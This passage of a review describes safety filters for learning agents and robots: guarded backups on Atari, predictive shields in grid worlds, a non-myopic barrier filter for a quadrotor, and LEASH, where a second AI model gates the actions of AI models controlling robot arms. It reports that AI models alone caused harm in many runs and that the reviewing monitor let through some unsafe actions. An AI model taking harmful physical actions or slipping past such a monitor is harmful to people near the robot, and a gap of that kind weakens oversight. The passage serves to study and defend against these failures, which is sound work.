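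In the two-action example, a guarded backup would keep the mistaken estimate for "off" at 29 degrees from making that state look attractive. The learner might still propose "off" there, because its policy update considers all actions. This design therefore depends on the Guardian staying in place.

The researchers tested the method on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play per game, plus recorded data. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, its average score was 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best of the other methods. The medians were almost the same, 1.25 and 1.23, so the higher average comes largely from some of the games.

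In six games, removing the Guardian entirely lowered scores by an average of 28 per cent. Removing only the guarded backup lowered them by 24 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from consistent value estimates rather than from blocking actions. In a safety test on the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. At least half the runs still ended in a violation, so the Guardian evidently did not prevent everything the test counted as one. The Atari results are weak evidence about machines whose safe actions must be worked out from uncertain dynamics.

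Neither approach helps when the surroundings change after training and the filter starts to block the agent's usual route. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent plan for the filter's interventions. Dyna-Q learns from both real transitions and transitions simulated with a model. The shield checks whether the agent's policy is safe for the next few steps. If it isn't, the agent copies its value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating what would happen with the shield active. A blocked action then gets the value of the action the shield would take instead.

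The agent acts on the copy of its estimates and leaves the originals unchanged. If it overwrote the originals while a gate was closed, it might keep avoiding the gate after the gate opened.

In a small grid world, the researchers blocked the agent's learned route with new obstacles. Without a shield the agent hit them, and with a simple shield that made it stop, it waited there for ever. With a planning horizon of 0 the agent moved back and forth in a loop. A horizon of 1 was enough to find the way round:

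| Method | New obstacles: path length relative to best | Closed gate: path length relative to best |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shield | Never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Retraining from experience | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The simple shield did best at the gate only because the gate opened after three steps, so waiting happened to be right. Planning also made each step slower. With new obstacles, a step took 1.15 seconds at horizon 1 and 1.76 seconds at horizon 2, compared with 0.72 seconds for the retrained agent. The grids had at most 49 cells. The method also assumes that someone has already supplied a safe fallback controller.

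### Small corrections that lead to large ones

Most filters make the smallest correction that is safe now, which can force larger corrections later. Suppose a car must lose 4 units of speed before a bend and the driver doesn't brake. A filter that acts only at the last moment has to remove all 4 at once. If the penalty for each correction is its square, the total penalty is 16, compared with 4 for removing 1 unit in each of four steps. This second kind of myopia can occur even when the filter checks an invariant set and the car is never in danger.

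Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network W to estimate the total cost of all future corrections from a given state. The filter then calculates how wasteful each permitted action is:

r = W(next state) − W(current state) + cost of correcting now.

If W is exact, r is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The filter chooses the permitted action that minimises

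½ · (cost of correcting now) + (λ/2) · (r above a tolerance)²,

where λ sets the importance of future corrections. The barrier condition remains a strict requirement, so an error in W can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe.

In one simulated flight, a quadrotor starts from rest with two obstacles ahead. The command from its ordinary controller is safe, so a standard filter leaves it unchanged. But r is 2.04 for that command, and with λ = 20 and no tolerance, the quantity to minimise is about 41.6. The new filter makes a correction with a cost of 0.72, which lowers the estimated future cost by about 0.70. This reduces r to 0.014 and the quantity to minimise to about 0.36. Over the whole flight, the cost of corrections was 93.6 with the new filter and 218.0 with the standard one, and the smallest gap to an obstacle was 22 centimetres instead of 6.

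The researchers then ran 90-step flights from 100 new starting states:

| Filter | Average cost of corrections | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Non-myopic filter | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

Every flight was safe and reached its goal. The non-myopic filter had a lower cost than the standard one from every start, and two more networks trained from different random initial values reduced the cost by similar amounts. The non-myopic filter got most of the benefit of planning ahead in about an eighth of the time.

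These conditions favoured the method, because the dynamics were known exactly and the obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing. The paper's limit on the total cost of a flight can be calculated only after the flight is over. W also estimates the corrections that one fixed controller will need, whereas a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy. The estimates would go out of date as the agent learned, so the method suits a finished policy better than one still in training. Autenrieb and colleagues did not test how learning affects the estimates.

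### When another AI model judges each action

The filters described so far require someone to express safety as rules or as limits on measurable quantities. That is difficult for a household robot that follows spoken or written instructions. For example, a robot arm can move a phone without hitting anything and still put it in a bowl of water.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with general-purpose AI models that control robot arms directly. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a power bank in water. Others are dangerous because of the route, a hazard that appears halfway through, a misleading note in the scene, or something the user said earlier. Near misses, such as carrying milk over a power strip, count as harm. Safe success means completing a safe task or refusing a harmful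 one.

The LEASH safety system adds a written policy of 13 rules, along with three checks called gates. The task gate reviews the instruction. The action gate reviews every action the robot's model proposes, using the current camera images and the last five actions. A second AI model scores each proposal between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks any that score 0.5 or below, so the robot's model must propose something else. The commit gate pauses long movements just before the robot opens its gripper or pours a liquid, because the scene may have changed since the action gate approved the movement. For example, a cat may have jumped into the basket.

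| Model controlling the robot | Harm, alone | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, alone | Safe success, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulation (276 runs each)* | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| *Real robot (13 runs each)* | | | | |
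| GPT-6 Astra | 15.4% | 0% | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38.5% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.1% | 0% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.4% | 0% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% | 53.8% |

LEASH reduced harm for every model without lowering safe success, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol it added less than 2 per cent to the average time of a simulated run. Four models caused no harm on the real robot, but this is weak evidence of safety because each was tested in only 13 runs. All four also failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. In most of these runs they never began the required movement.

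The comparison doesn't show how much the gates contributed, because the models running alone had neither the gates nor the 13 rules. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. For these two models, more than 99.9 per cent of the actions and operations that the later gates approved were safe, but models that follow the rules rarely propose harmful actions. When GPT-6 Luna controlled the robot, the action gate let through 25 to 33 unsafe actions, depending on which model did the scoring. No one can say how many safe actions the gates blocked, because blocked actions never ran.

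The action gate resembles a one-step check, but its score is a model's judgement rather than a computed worst case. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't guarantee a safe next state, whereas a worst-case check does if the true model is in its uncertainty set. The reviewing model produces a single assessment of the scene, and its score won't necessarily be lower when the images are unclear. The only evidence of its reliability is its record on past cases, which may not resemble the next one. However, it can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down as a limit on the robot's state.

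*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) evaluates a computed alternative, a filter that tests a robot's planned actions in an exact simulator before the robot carries them out. Across eight combinations of robot policy and benchmark, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Real kitchens don't have exact simulators, and someone would still have to define which outcomes count as unsafe. A reviewing model could set a rule, such as keeping the milk away from the power strip, and a computed check could then keep the arm's path clear of the strip.
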